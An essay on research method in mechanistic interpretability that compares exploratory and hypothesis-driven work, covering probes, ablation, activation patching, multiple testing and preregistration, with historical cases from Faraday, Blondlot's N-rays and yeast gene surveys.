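# Exploratory and hypothesis-driven research in mechanistic interpretability

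## What interpretability researchers study and the two ways of working

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs, by examining and altering its internal parts. Developers design a training process that automatically adjusts a network until it does well on examples. The field exists because nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand it either.

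Mechanistic interpretability researchers disagree about how to study neural networks. Some of the disagreement is about tools, but much of it is over how far to explore without a fixed question and how far to test hypotheses stated in advance, which is an older question in science. The arguments on each side are hard to follow without some idea of what there is to study inside a network.

### The parts of a network

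A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. A neuron is the smallest computing unit. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 and no constant has an activation of 5 when its inputs are 2 and 1, and an activation of 1 when those inputs are swapped.

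Most current work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position, called the residual stream. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add to this list. An attention head moves information between positions by computing how much each other position matters to the current one and copying across a weighted mixture of their information. An MLP is a block of neurons that transforms each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream after any layer as the sum of the numbers that encoded the input and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, leaving aside a rescaling step. Researchers can therefore isolate one head's contribution and remove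 it.

Early researchers hoped to explain networks neuron by neuron, but many neurons respond strongly to several things that humans see as unrelated (polysemanticity). Attention has therefore shifted to features. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across many neurons. Researchers may still return to neurons, since Barez and colleagues cite recent work in which the wide middle layer of an MLP proved more interpretable as it stands than this history would suggest. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also object that researchers use "feature" both for something in the model (a neuron, a direction) and for something in the input (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge). Asking which properties a network represents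 is different from asking which of its parts represent them, and an answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to the other.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out a particular task. For example, suppose a small transformer has received the tokens A B C A B and should predict C. In an early layer, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also contains information about B. In a later layer, when a second head processes the final B, it attends to that position and raises the score of C as the next token. These two heads and the link between them form a circuit for continuing repeated sequences.

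### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. To test whether a model's activations encode the language of its input, a researcher might run a thousand French and English sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier to tell the two languages apart. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about the language, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probing only to generate hypotheses.

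*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) gives a clear example from small networks trained on simulated fluid flow. One direction in the activations tracked a property of the flow almost perfectly, yet pushing the activations along that direction changed nothing in the output. A property can also be readable without the network having learned it. In an untrained network, Modgil found a direction that tracked the flow's energy with a correlation of 0.95, because energy is easy to compute from the input.

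Researchers use ablation, activation patching and steering to test causes by intervening on the model. In ablation, they set a component's activation to zero or to some average value and measure how much performance drops. If performance on a task collapses, the component was necessary for it. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit is sufficient alone. Small circuits seldom pass both tests, and Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

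Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries something relevant to the difference between the prompts. Researchers can measure the shift using the model's score for Rome minus its score for Paris. Suppose this is −4 on the France prompt, +4 on the Italy prompt, and +2 on the France prompt after the patch. The patch has then moved the model 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, a recovery of 0.75. The experiment gives no information about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

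In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it generates text and observes how its behaviour changes. Researchers have found, for instance, a single direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that this finding does not rule out other structures in the same model that may also govern refusal.

### Exploring and testing

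Researchers can use any of these methods either to explore or to test a hypothesis. With ablation, for example, the procedure is nearly the same in both cases. A researcher might ablate every attention head in turn to see what breaks, or ablate one head to test a written hypothesis that the model will then confuse two names.

In *Exploratory Experimentation* (2002), the physicist Neil Ribe and the historian of science Friedrich Steinle describe the exploratory style as a method of systematically and extensively varying experimental conditions to discover which of them influence a phenomenon or are necessary to it. Researchers tend to work this way when nobody yet has a good set of concepts for the subject, and the concepts develop along with the experiments. Ribe and Steinle's leading example is Goethe's work on colour (another is Faraday's on electromagnetism). Goethe looked at painted images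 through a prism and varied their shape, size, colour and orientation, the angle of the prism, and its distance from the images. He found that coloured fringes appear at borders between black and white that run parallel to the prism's axis.

Hypothesis-driven research means designing an observation or experiment to decide whether a stated claim is true. Ribe and Steinle take their description from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that the theoretician "puts certain definite questions to the experimenter", who then tries to get a decisive answer to those questions "and to no others". On this view, one well-chosen experiment can settle a dispute, as Newton also thought. When a critic, Anthony Lucas, sent in a batch of new optical experiments that Lucas said Newton's theory could not explain, Newton replied "where one will do, what need of many?" and told him to try only the crucial one.

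Researchers can use measurements to explore, and they can test a prediction without any. Edwin Land's experiments on colour vision, which began in the 1950s, are an example of both. Land projected two black-and-white transparencies of one scene on top of each other, one in red light and the other in ordinary white light. Classical colour theory predicted only shades of pink, but observers saw something close to the full colours of the scene, so the prediction failed without anyone measuring anything. Land then ran 22 variations on the set-up to find out what the effect depended on. Later exploratory work used instruments that set wavelengths precisely, and observers matched what they saw against a standard set of 1,150 colour chips.

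Ribe and Steinle describe the two styles as parts of a spectrum. Land's own programme moved along it. His early results suggested that the eye responds to how much light a surface reflects, whatever the illumination, and he designed later experiments around that idea. Newton once painted the two halves of a card in different colours, looked at it through a prism, varied the colours and tabulated the fringes. He interpreted every fringe by a theory of light particles, though his procedure looks just like Goethe's. A piece of work's place on the spectrum depends on how far a prior claim guides the choice and interpretation of its experiments, which an outsider may not be able to tell from the experiments alone.

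In Ribe and Steinle's view, whether a problem suits exploratory or hypothesis-driven work depends on how developed the field is, how complex the system is, and what sort of knowledge the researcher wants. The first two criteria seem to favor exploration in interpretability, a young field that studies complex systems. The choice of tool also affects how exploratory the work can be. A probe can find only the concept that its labels define, so the researcher must start with a guess about what might be there. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. It doesn't need a list of concepts beforehand, though someone must still work out what the items mean.

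### Nanda's four stages

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has supervised more than twenty papers, treats the two styles as phases of a single project. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he names four stages and gives each of the last three a "north star", an aim for deciding what to do next.

| Stage | Aim |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a problem or area |
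| Exploration | Gain information |
| Understanding | Gain evidence for and against key hypotheses, enough to convince oneself |
| Distillation | Compress the findings into concise, rigorous truth and communicate it |

A project might enter exploration with only a question, such as what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. It moves to the understanding stage once the researcher has a hypothesis specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would show it to be true or false. Nanda's example is the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the special marker that ends the user's turn. Distillation requires stronger evidence, because it must persuade a sceptical outsider. The researcher may return to exploration after odd results, which Nanda regards as normal.

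Junior researchers often get stuck early in a project because, according to Nanda, they think they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They believe they should have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad for having neither. Nanda advises them to run many quick experiments, plot things in different ways, and keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time spent.

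Nanda's account is presented as one supervisor's experience, with no comparison group of projects run differently. It is a believable description of how hypotheses arise in a young field, and it agrees with what Ribe and Steinle found in the history of physics. The move from exploration to understanding is delicate, and for this Nanda relies on researchers' own discipline in looking for alternative explanations, building strong baselines and checking for bugs. These are good habits, but they may not be enough, because by the time researchers have a hypothesis worth testing, they have usually spent weeks with the data that suggested it.

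### Why the data that suggested a hypothesis cannot confirm it

Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts, half of them rude, and records 100 neurons, none of them related to rudeness. Each neuron will still show some correlation with rudeness by chance. With 50 prompts, these correlations typically fall within about 0.14 of zero, but the largest will be around 0.35. The researcher picks that neuron and hypothesizes that it detects rudeness. Checking the hypothesis on the same 50 prompts gives 0.35 again, because it repeats the measurement that led the researcher to pick the neuron. On 50 new prompts, the neuron's expected correlation with rudeness is zero.

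The general calculation is short. Let a be the false-alarm rate of a statistical test, the probability that it reports an effect where none exists; by convention researchers often accept 0.05. One such test avoids a false alarm with probability 1 − a. If m tests are independent, they all avoid one with probability (1 − a)^m, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − a)^m.

For a = 0.05 and m = 100, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, and the researcher should expect five of them. With only 14 tests, the chance is already above one half. Neurons in the same network are rarely independent, and overlap between tests generally lowers the chance (a hundred copies of one test would give 5%), but researchers can't rely on that reduction when they screen a layer of several thousand neurons.

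There are two standard ways to limit these false positives. One is to make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold a by the number of tests, so each of the hundred must pass at 0.0005, and the overall chance of a false positive falls to about 4.9%. However, real but modest effects will often fail too. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for circuit research, where researchers routinely screen thousands of neurons. The other way is to pick the best candidate and test it alone on fresh data, which brings the false-positive rate back to 5%. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot insisted on this as early as 1969. In a passage quoted in In-Mind's *A Perfect Storm*, he wrote that a result's scientific significance depends largely on whether the researcher formulated the hypothesis beforehand and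 could test it against "genuinely new materials".

Interpretability researchers can usually write more prompts in an afternoon, whereas a psychologist who wants more data must recruit more people. But when researchers form a hypothesis on one model and confirm it with new prompts on the same model, they have tested it only for that model.

### Fixing the test in advance

Correcting for m, the number of tests, can be hard because researchers may not keep track of every analysis they try. A patching experiment requires choosing the prompts, what to insert in place of the original activation, how to score the output, and what threshold counts as an effect. With three reasonable options for each, there are 81 possible analyses. Someone who tries five and reports only the most striking has still run five tests. Psychologists call this "researcher degrees of freedom", which *Preregistration in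 diverse contexts* explains as undisclosed flexibility in how researchers design a study, collect its data or analyse them. It need not involve dishonesty. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that people can fit a hypothesis to results they have already seen without noticing, because hindsight makes them feel they had expected those results.

Researchers' choices affect results in interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that standard scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour change with how the researcher intervenes on the model. They also observe that circuit papers usually present only the final description, not the repeated guessing and checking that led to it, so readers can't tell how many guesses failed. Researchers may also have settled on a prompt's wording precisely because it gave the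 expected pattern, so *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which they disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried and on which models.

In a prespecified test, the researcher fixes the hypothesis, measure and pass mark before seeing the data. The test is preregistered if the researcher also records them publicly, normally in a time-stamped document. Writing the plan down privately guards researchers against their own hindsight, but everyone else has to take it on trust. A public plan lets outsiders compare it with the paper, and leaves a record of failed tests that nobody wrote up.

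Modgil's fluid-flow experiments applied the procedure to a network's internals. Modgil committed the hypotheses, decision rules and analysis code first, then opened each set of test data once. One hypothesis predicted a direction that would control the shape of the flow, and the rule required it to appear in at least four of five training runs from fresh random starts. It appeared in three, which would have been easy to describe as "most runs" without the rule. Under the rule, the overall verdict on that study was "partially supported". Modgil also reported exploratory results, and labelled every result as confirmatory, exploratory or chosen after the fact. The whole programme took about 70 hours of computing on one consumer graphics card, so expense is not a good reason to skip the procedure at that scale.

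Preregistration is still unusual in machine learning, though the NeurIPS conference ran trials of it in 2020 and 2021. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents the reforms psychology made after its replication crisis, including preregistration, as a precedent for interpretability. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, however, argues that preregistration is unnecessary for valid statistical inference and can even harm it. The arithmetic above supports the first claim, because a researcher who reports every test and corrects for their number has a sound result whether or not the tests were registered. Registration does, however, give others a reason to believe that the list of tests is complete.

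Prespecifying an analysis is also different from testing a hypothesis, though people often confuse the two, as *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* notes. An explorer can decide beforehand which heads to ablate, which prompts to use, and how to summarise the results, without predicting what those results will be. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends preregistering such exploratory work too.

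### Bias, illusion and waste

Confirmation bias is one reason the balance between exploring and testing matters in practice. It is the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence that fits what one already believes. Interpretability research is prone to it because researchers commonly work out what a neuron or direction means by reading the inputs that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Sharkey and colleagues object that this method depends on the reader's prior beliefs and may lead people to find human concepts in a model that works with unfamiliar ones. Publication can make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues criticize papers that show carefully selected examples and leave out the failures.

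Researchers can reach illusory findings even when they have no favourite theory. An interpretability illusion is an explanation of a network that looks well supported but does not describe what the network computes. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case in which people examined the text that most strongly activated particular directions in BERT, an early language model. They interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Each interpretation was plausible, and anyone who had used only one collection would have had no reason to doubt it.

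Wasted effort is the hardest of the three to see, because researchers rarely publish projects they should have abandoned early. Exploration can wander, and a rigorous test of a badly posed hypothesis can waste just as much time. Barez and colleagues report that training one type of interpretable replacement for parts of a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours on graphics processors, and they worry about money and people being drawn away from other safety work. Guarding against bias and illusion also takes resources. Barez and colleagues want researchers to repeat analyses with different random starts, compare them with simple baselines and run tests with human readers, but they concede that doing all of this could be prohibitively expensive in a large study.

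## Faraday's electromagnetism and Blondlot's N-rays

Physicists explored without a settled theory long before interpretability researchers did, and some left notebooks and letters detailed enough for historians to follow their work almost day by day. Standard examples of such exploration are Michael Faraday's success with electromagnetism in 1821 and 1831 and René Blondlot's failure in 1903, when he claimed to have discovered N-rays, which do not exist.

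### The needle and the wire

In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Oersted discovered that a wire carrying an electric current moves a nearby magnetic needle. Faraday was then a chemical assistant at the Royal Institution in London. According to *Frank James on Davy, Faraday, and electro-magnetic rotations*, Faraday came to the subject through a review article, for which he began repeating other people's experiments on 3 September 1821. Physicists of the time described such forces as attractions and repulsions, which implied that a vertical wire beside a needle should have four positions, one attractive and one repulsive for each pole.

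Faraday's *On some new Electro-Magnetical Motions, and on the Theory of Magnetism* reported eight positions in which a current-carrying wire attracted or repelled a magnetic needle. Faraday kept the wire on one side of the needle and slid the needle along, moving its northern tip towards the wire. The wire attracted the needle at first, then repelled it near the tip. He inferred that the true pole is slightly in from the tip and tends to revolve around the wire.

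Circular motion of the pole around the wire can look like both attraction and repulsion. Suppose the wire is a short distance to one side of the needle, and s is how far the pole lies beyond the wire, measured along the needle. If the force on the pole acts at right angles to the line joining it to the wire, the part of the force that moves the pole towards the wire's side is proportional to s. This part changes sign when the wire passes the pole, so the needle seems to be attracted on one side of that point and repelled on the other. Faraday concluded that "there is no attraction between the wire and either pole of a magnet". In a letter a few days later, *Faraday to Charles-Gaspard De La Rive 12 September 1821*, he called the usual attractions and repulsions "deceptions".

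He then tried to produce the motion. His first device, a bent wire that could turn freely, swung round until it hit the magnet. So he fixed a bar magnet upright in a basin of mercury, which conducts electricity and lets a wire move through it, and hung a wire with its lower end in the mercury. When he connected the battery, the wire circled the magnet for as long as the current flowed. A weighted magnet floating upright in the mercury likewise circled a fixed wire.

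### From one wire to the solenoid

A solenoid, a wire wound into a long cylindrical coil, behaves much like a bar magnet when it carries a current. Its two ends seem to attract and repel magnetic poles, which appears to conflict with Faraday's claim that wires do not attract poles. Faraday treated the single wire as the simple case and worked towards the coil by small changes.

When two parallel wires carried current in the same direction, a floating magnetic pole circled both as if they were a single wire. When the currents ran in opposite directions, a pole midway between the wires moved in a straight line. The circular motions around the two wires combined to produce this path, which looked like attraction on one side and repulsion on the other. Faraday next considered a wire bent into a ring, every part of which pushes the pole the same way through the middle. A flat spiral strengthens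 this push, and iron filings stood up in cones at its centre. A solenoid, which is a stack of rings, spreads the push along an axis and leaves what look like two poles at the ends.

Faraday's work is a textbook case of exploration, but it included a test of this account. If the ends of a coil are only places where circular motions accumulate, a magnetic pole approaching one end from outside should not stop there. Faraday wound a coil about three inches long round a glass tube and floated a needle of nearly the same length in front of it. The needle's pole entered the tube and continued to the far end, drawing the whole needle in after it. An end that simply attracted the pole would have held it at the entrance.

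Faraday also listed three ways in which coils and magnets differed. He reported that he had tried and failed to magnetise a hollow steel cylinder so that it would act like a coil.

### Induction in 1831

Ten years later Faraday found that magnetism could produce a current, an effect now called electromagnetic induction. This time he was looking for a particular effect. In *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, he explained that every current has a magnetic action around it, so it seemed extraordinary that a good conductor placed within that action should have no current of its own. By his count, some fifty people with the same hope had tried similar experiments without getting what they expected.

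In late August Faraday wound two sets of coils on opposite sides of an iron ring six inches across. He connected one set to a battery and the other to a galvanometer, an instrument whose needle swings when a current passes. The needle jumped when he connected the battery, then returned to rest although the battery's current was still flowing. When he broke the connection, it jumped the other way. Faraday thought the brevity of the effect was enough to explain the earlier failures. Someone waiting for a steady current could easily miss or dismiss a brief movement of the needle.

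*Exploratory Experimentation*, Ribe and Steinle's article, recounts that Faraday kept the discovery secret and spent several months varying the arrangement. He did not know whether the cause was the ring's magnetism, the first coil's magnetism or some direct influence between the coils, and he could not say why only switching mattered. The Royal Society heard his paper on 24 November. Several of the variations Faraday described in it removed one possible cause each:

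- He pushed a bar magnet into a coil and pulled it out again. The needle swung each time, in opposite directions, so the effect did not need a battery.
- He stretched two wires in matching zigzags on two boards, ran a steady current through one, and moved the boards together and apart. The needle swung only while they moved, so the effect did not depend on some peculiarity of making or breaking contact.
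- He turned a copper disc between the poles of a large magnet and got a current that lasted as long as the disc kept turning.
- He carried a strip of copper between the poles end first, with the galvanometer connected to its ends, and got nothing. As soon as he moved it sideways, the needle swung.

Motion clearly mattered, but Faraday still had to work out what the motion was relative to. He tried describing it in terms of the magnetic poles, the directions of the wire and the magnet, the points of the compass, and the tiny circular currents that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère hypothesized inside magnets. None of these gave a rule that agreed with all the results. Then he tried the curves that iron filings form around a magnet. People had long known of these patterns, but Ribe and Steinle say that nobody had considered them more than a curiosity. Faraday found that a current arises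 when the wire cuts the curves, and this single rule covered all the results.

The rule in the 1831 paper gives the direction of the current, which reverses if the wire crosses the magnetic curves from the opposite side. Faraday called the rule "very simple, although rather difficult to express", and suggested picturing the wire as a knife blade. In modern terms, a straight wire of length L moving at speed v squarely across a magnetic field of strength B has a voltage of BLv between its ends. A wire moving along the curves has no voltage between its ends, whatever its speed.

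Nobody could have prespecified a test of this law in August 1831, because the hypothesis would have had to mention cutting magnetic curves, and until that autumn nobody had used these curves to explain how currents arise. Faraday found the terms needed to state the law by varying his experiments for months.

Faraday's law gained some support by explaining an old puzzle. The French physicist François Arago had found that a spinning copper disc drags a magnet round with it, although the two have no effect on each other at rest. On Faraday's law, the moving copper cuts the curves, and the resulting currents push the magnet just as the wire had in 1821. The currents stop when the disc does, so a still disc has no effect. This evidence was not entirely fresh, because Faraday had wondered about a link with Arago's disc within days of the ring experiment and had used discs in his search. A more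 independent check came from Leopoldo Nobili and Vincenzo Antinori in Italy, who read a letter in which Faraday briefly described the work. By the end of January 1832 they had obtained many of the same results. They could not get or could not understand others, which Faraday put down to the shortness of his account.

### Steinle's account and Newton's crucial experiment

Steinle built his account of the exploratory style on cases like these. *Entering New Fields* (Steinle, 1997) argues that such work follows systematic guidelines even though no specific theory drives it. In his article with Ribe, the aim is to find an elementary effect with only the essential conditions and then connect other effects to it through a chain of close intermediate steps, as Faraday connected the solenoid to the single wire. Goethe thought that joining "the closest to the closest" in this way plays the role in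 experiments that deduction plays in mathematics, because any leap would be visible. On this view, an isolated experiment carries little weight.

Newton based his argument about light almost entirely on one crucial experiment. He spread sunlight into a spectrum with a prism, then passed a narrow part of the spectrum through a small hole and a second prism. Light from the blue end bent more at the second prism than light from the red end, just as it had at the first. Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays, each with its own fixed degree of bending, whereas rival theories held that a prism creates colour by modifying the light. In 1672 he described his conclusion as "not an Hypothesis but most rigid consequence".

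One experiment could do so much because Newton already had the necessary concept, a ray with a fixed degree of bending, and had rivals who denied that such rays existed. Faraday had no equivalent when he first saw the needle jump. Newton's method did not protect him from bias, either. His scheme for mixing colours implied that two of them could make white, but he never managed to produce white from two colours. Ribe and Steinle report that he dismissed such problems as "Curiosities of little or no moment".

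### How free of theory were Faraday and Ampère?

Steinle's account depends on Faraday having worked without a specific theory, an impression Faraday himself encouraged. He told De la Rive that he was "naturally sceptical on philosophical theories" and complained that theory made up most of what Ampère had published.

By 1821 the chemist William Hyde Wollaston had already proposed that a magnetic current ran round the axis of the wire, which he called vertiginous magnetism, and had hoped to make a wire spin on itself. James places Faraday and Wollaston together at some of Humphry Davy's electromagnetic experiments that year. Faraday credited Wollaston's idea in print and tried to make a wire and a magnet spin on their own axes, but saw neither spin. Wollaston probably prepared him to think of circles, but Faraday found the particular motion, a pole travelling round a wire, by watching the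 needle.

In 1831 Faraday was looking for an effect he had reasons to expect, and he brought his own theory to the search. He supposed that a wire near a steady current enters a hidden "electro-tonic state", and he looked for the return current that should appear when the state ended. He found none, but he kept the state in his paper and gave two reasons why nobody should have expected to see the current. If he had fixed a pass mark beforehand, the idea would have failed. Faraday's variations of his experiments also did not lead him straight to the law. He was at first wrong about the direction of induced currents, a mistake examined in a study by J. Romo and M. G. Doncel that Steinle cites.

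Ampère is a harder case for Steinle. Steinle (2002), in *Challenging Established Concepts*, treats Ampère's early work as exploratory too. The paper opens with a remark by the physician and philosopher Ludwik Fleck that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are. Hofmann (1987), in *Ampère's Invention of Equilibrium Apparatus*, calls Ampère a "wildly enthusiastic theoretician" whose philosophical views motivated and structured his research, but agrees that his first months produced many results he had not planned. Ampère assumed from early on that the force between two small pieces of current acts along the straight line joining them, and he interpreted his observations on that assumption. Historians can't fully settle how much theory came first, because they dispute the order of his discoveries in the autumn of 1820. L. Pearce Williams dates one unexpected result to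 25 September, but Hofmann objects that no document supports the date.

Ampère's and Faraday's publications reveal little about how they reached their results. In the title of his 1826 treatise, Ampère claimed to have deduced his theory solely from experience. Faraday warned readers of his 1831 paper that he was describing his results "not as they were obtained" but in the most concise order. Steinle therefore based his book *Exploratory Experiments* on laboratory notes, diaries, letters and the two men's dealings with instrument makers. A future historian would have the same difficulty with circuit papers in interpretability, which usually leave out the failed guesses.

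I would not want to defend the claim that Faraday had no theory in mind.

Faraday's work counts as exploratory even though his background beliefs guided where he looked, because he had no theory of the effect to determine which experiments to run or how to describe the results. Philosophers have since applied the term "exploratory experimentation" more widely. Elliott (2007) applies it to nanotechnology, and others apply it to surveys with high-throughput instruments, which are very different from Faraday working alone with a needle and a basin of mercury.

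Steinle's account has two limits that matter more for interpretability. First, Faraday and Ampère studied much the same phenomena but, as Steinle stresses, arrived at incompatible theories. Exploration gave each of them workable concepts but didn't show whose were right. Second, Steinle's cases are mostly successes, so they can't show how often exploration fails.

### N-rays

Ribe and Steinle count Wilhelm Röntgen's first work on X-rays, in 1895, among the successes of exploration. Eight years later Blondlot, a well-known physicist at the University of Nancy, was trying to answer a specific question, whether X-rays are polarised. If they were, their effect should be strong in some planes and absent in others. His detector was a small electric spark, which was supposed to brighten when the rays reached it. He thought he saw it brighten where X-rays should have had no effect, and concluded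 he had found a new kind of ray.

Blondlot then explored the rays' properties. He reported that they came from certain lamps, that quartz and brick could store them, and that a faintly glowing phosphorescent screen would detect them as well as a spark could. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, adds two odd exceptions, green wood and metal soaked in ether or chloroform, which were said to give off no N-rays. Each finding depended on someone in a dark room judging by eye whether a dim light had become slightly brighter.

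Other people saw the change too. Hines counts at least 30 confirming papers within a year of the announcement, and a popular later estimate is 300 papers by 100 experimenters over three years. But many skilled physicists, including Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, saw nothing. In September 1904 the American physicist Robert W. Wood, who had read the reports with some disbelief, went to see the experiments for himself.

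### Wood in the dark laboratory

Wood described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. His hosts first showed him a spark that was supposed to dim when someone put a hand in the path of the rays. Wood saw no change, and they told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. So he asked them to watch the screen and call out when he moved his hand into or out of the path. They were wrong every time, and they announced that the screen was turning bright and dark while his hand was still.

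The next experiment used an aluminium prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenter located the spectrum's bright and dark places by moving a thin glowing line across it. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the bright and dark places stayed where they had been. *September 1904*, the American Physical Society's retelling, centres on this, but Wood gave it only half a sentence. He wrote more about his next test, in which he asked his hosts whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or to the right. They were wrong all three times and blamed fatigue.

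A person guessing would give three wrong answers in a row one time in eight. If the rays were real and plain enough for an observer to name the correct side 95% of the time, this would happen only about once in 8,000 attempts. The result is therefore a thousand times more likely if the observers were guessing.

The last demonstration used a steel file said to give off rays that sharpened eyesight. Wood's host could see the hands of a dimly lit clock when the file was near his eyes, but not when it was taken away. Wood secretly swapped the file for a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and the host could still see the hands.

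Blondlot's side also had photographs, which look like better evidence than eyesight. The experimenter made them by moving the plate by hand every five seconds, so that one image formed with the rays and the other without. In his letter in Hines, Wood points out that the experimenter knew which image was which and could have unintentionally held the plate a fraction of a second longer on one side. The spark's brightness also varied by about 25%.

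Wood was a sceptic who spent about three hours in one laboratory, so his own failure to see any brightening proves little. His hosts' answers are much stronger evidence because they did not depend on his eyesight or opinion.

### The missing safeguard

Blondlot and his colleagues did not blind their experiments, so they knew when the rays should be present. They were also judging changes at the limit of what the eye can detect, so their expectations could determine what they reported seeing. Dozens of confirmations added little evidence because the other observers used the same method with the same knowledge, and they all erred in the same direction. Hines suggests that national pride may also have contributed, since a German had discovered X-rays, but blinding would have exposed the error whatever its cause.

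The N-ray error began in an experiment designed to answer a definite question, and later exploration multiplied it but did not cause it. Faraday did not blind himself either, but he had less need to, because anyone in the room could have read his galvanometer. With a strong battery, the current from his iron ring made the needle spin round four or five times. He also checked that the copper disc gave no current when he took the magnet away. Testing a hypothesis does not by itself prevent errors. Faraday mentions that Augustin Fresnel, while looking for electricity from magnets, published a success that was imaginary. Fresnel withdrew the claim after he repeated the trials more carefully and found nothing.

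Interpretability researchers are closer to Blondlot's position when they label a neuron from its most activating inputs, since they know which inputs those are and the theme can be faint. A version of Wood's test would give a second person the proposed description and a mixed set of new inputs, and ask which ones activate the neuron. (Some patterns are plain enough that a blind check seems unnecessary, a question that the work on curve detectors raises.)

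Wood ended by proposing a test that his hosts could run themselves. N-rays were supposed to pass through dry paper but not wet paper, so he suggested sealing each kind between sheets of aluminium to make two screens that looked identical. One person would choose the screen for each photograph and record the choice, and another, who did not know it, would take a dozen or more photographs. If a coin toss decided the screen each time, someone guessing would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of identifying it correctly for twelve photographs. Wood thought a day of this would be enough. Over the previous year, physicists had spent days and weeks trying to repeat the original experiments. After his letter, the French Academy received only one more paper confirming the rays, though Blondlot kept looking for them after he retired in 1909.

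## Cell-cycle genes and depression genes: surveys and chosen targets

Faraday and Blondlot took one reading at a time, from a needle or a spark. In the 1990s biologists got instruments that take thousands of readings at once, and many biologists stopped choosing a target before they measured. We can compare these surveys with targeted tests in two areas where researchers used both. Biologists studied which genes become more and less active as a yeast cell divides, and psychiatric geneticists studied which genes make people prone to depression. The targeted work on yeast was slow but mostly sound, while the targeted work on depression produced a large literature that is probably wrong.

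### One gene at a time

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (mRNA) and building a protein from the copy. The amount of a gene's mRNA is therefore a rough measure of how active the gene is.

In the early 1980s Lynna Hereford and colleagues wanted to know how yeast controls its histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. A cell needs more histones when it copies its DNA, and biologists already knew that histone levels change over the cell cycle, the sequence of growth, copying and division. Franklin's *Exploratory Experiments* (2005) describes the two explanations the group considered. Either the cell varies the amount of histone mRNA, or it keeps the mRNA steady and varies how fast it makes protein from it.

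The group collected mRNA every few minutes from yeast cells that were all at the same stage, and measured the histone mRNA with a Northern blot, which separates RNA by size on a gel and uses a labelled probe that sticks only to the mRNA of one chosen gene. The amount of histone mRNA rose and fell sharply, so the first explanation was at least partly right.

A blot could take more than a day and gave one measurement. Biologists using such methods found about 100 cell-cycle genes in two decades, and they needed a reason to pick each one. Hereford's group believed that "only a small number" of genes followed the cycle, so it made sense to study the genes they already suspected. But they could not have discovered that this belief was wrong by testing only those genes.

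### Every gene at once

A microarray is a glass slide with a grid of spots, each holding DNA from one gene. The researcher copies the mRNA from a sample into DNA, which is more stable, and dyes the copies red. Copies from a comparison sample are dyed green. The researcher then washes both over the slide, and the copies stick to the spots that match them. If a spot is more red than green, its gene is more active in the first sample than in the comparison sample.

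In *Comprehensive Identification of Cell Cycle–regulated Genes of the Yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Spellman, Sherlock and colleagues (1998) set out to catalogue every yeast gene whose mRNA level rises and falls with the cell cycle, with no particular gene in mind. Each way of bringing cells to the same stage introduces its own artefacts, so they used three. They stopped one culture with a mating pheromone, stopped a heat-sensitive mutant by warming it, and used a centrifuge to pick out small young cells without stopping them. They then sampled the cultures as the cells divided and collected about 400,000 measurements, equivalent to about 65 slides of 6,200 genes each.

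Each gene got a score for how well its readings fitted a wave that repeats once per cell cycle. If x(t) is the reading at time t (the logarithm of the ratio of red to green) and ω sets the length of the wave, the core of the score is

A = Σ x(t) sin(ωt), B = Σ x(t) cos(ωt), score = √(A² + B²).

Using both a sine and a cosine lets a gene score well wherever in the cycle it peaks. Suppose eight readings taken a quarter of a cycle apart are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0. Then A is 0 and B is 4, so the score is 4. The same readings in the order 1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0 score 0, because they don't rise and fall once per cycle.

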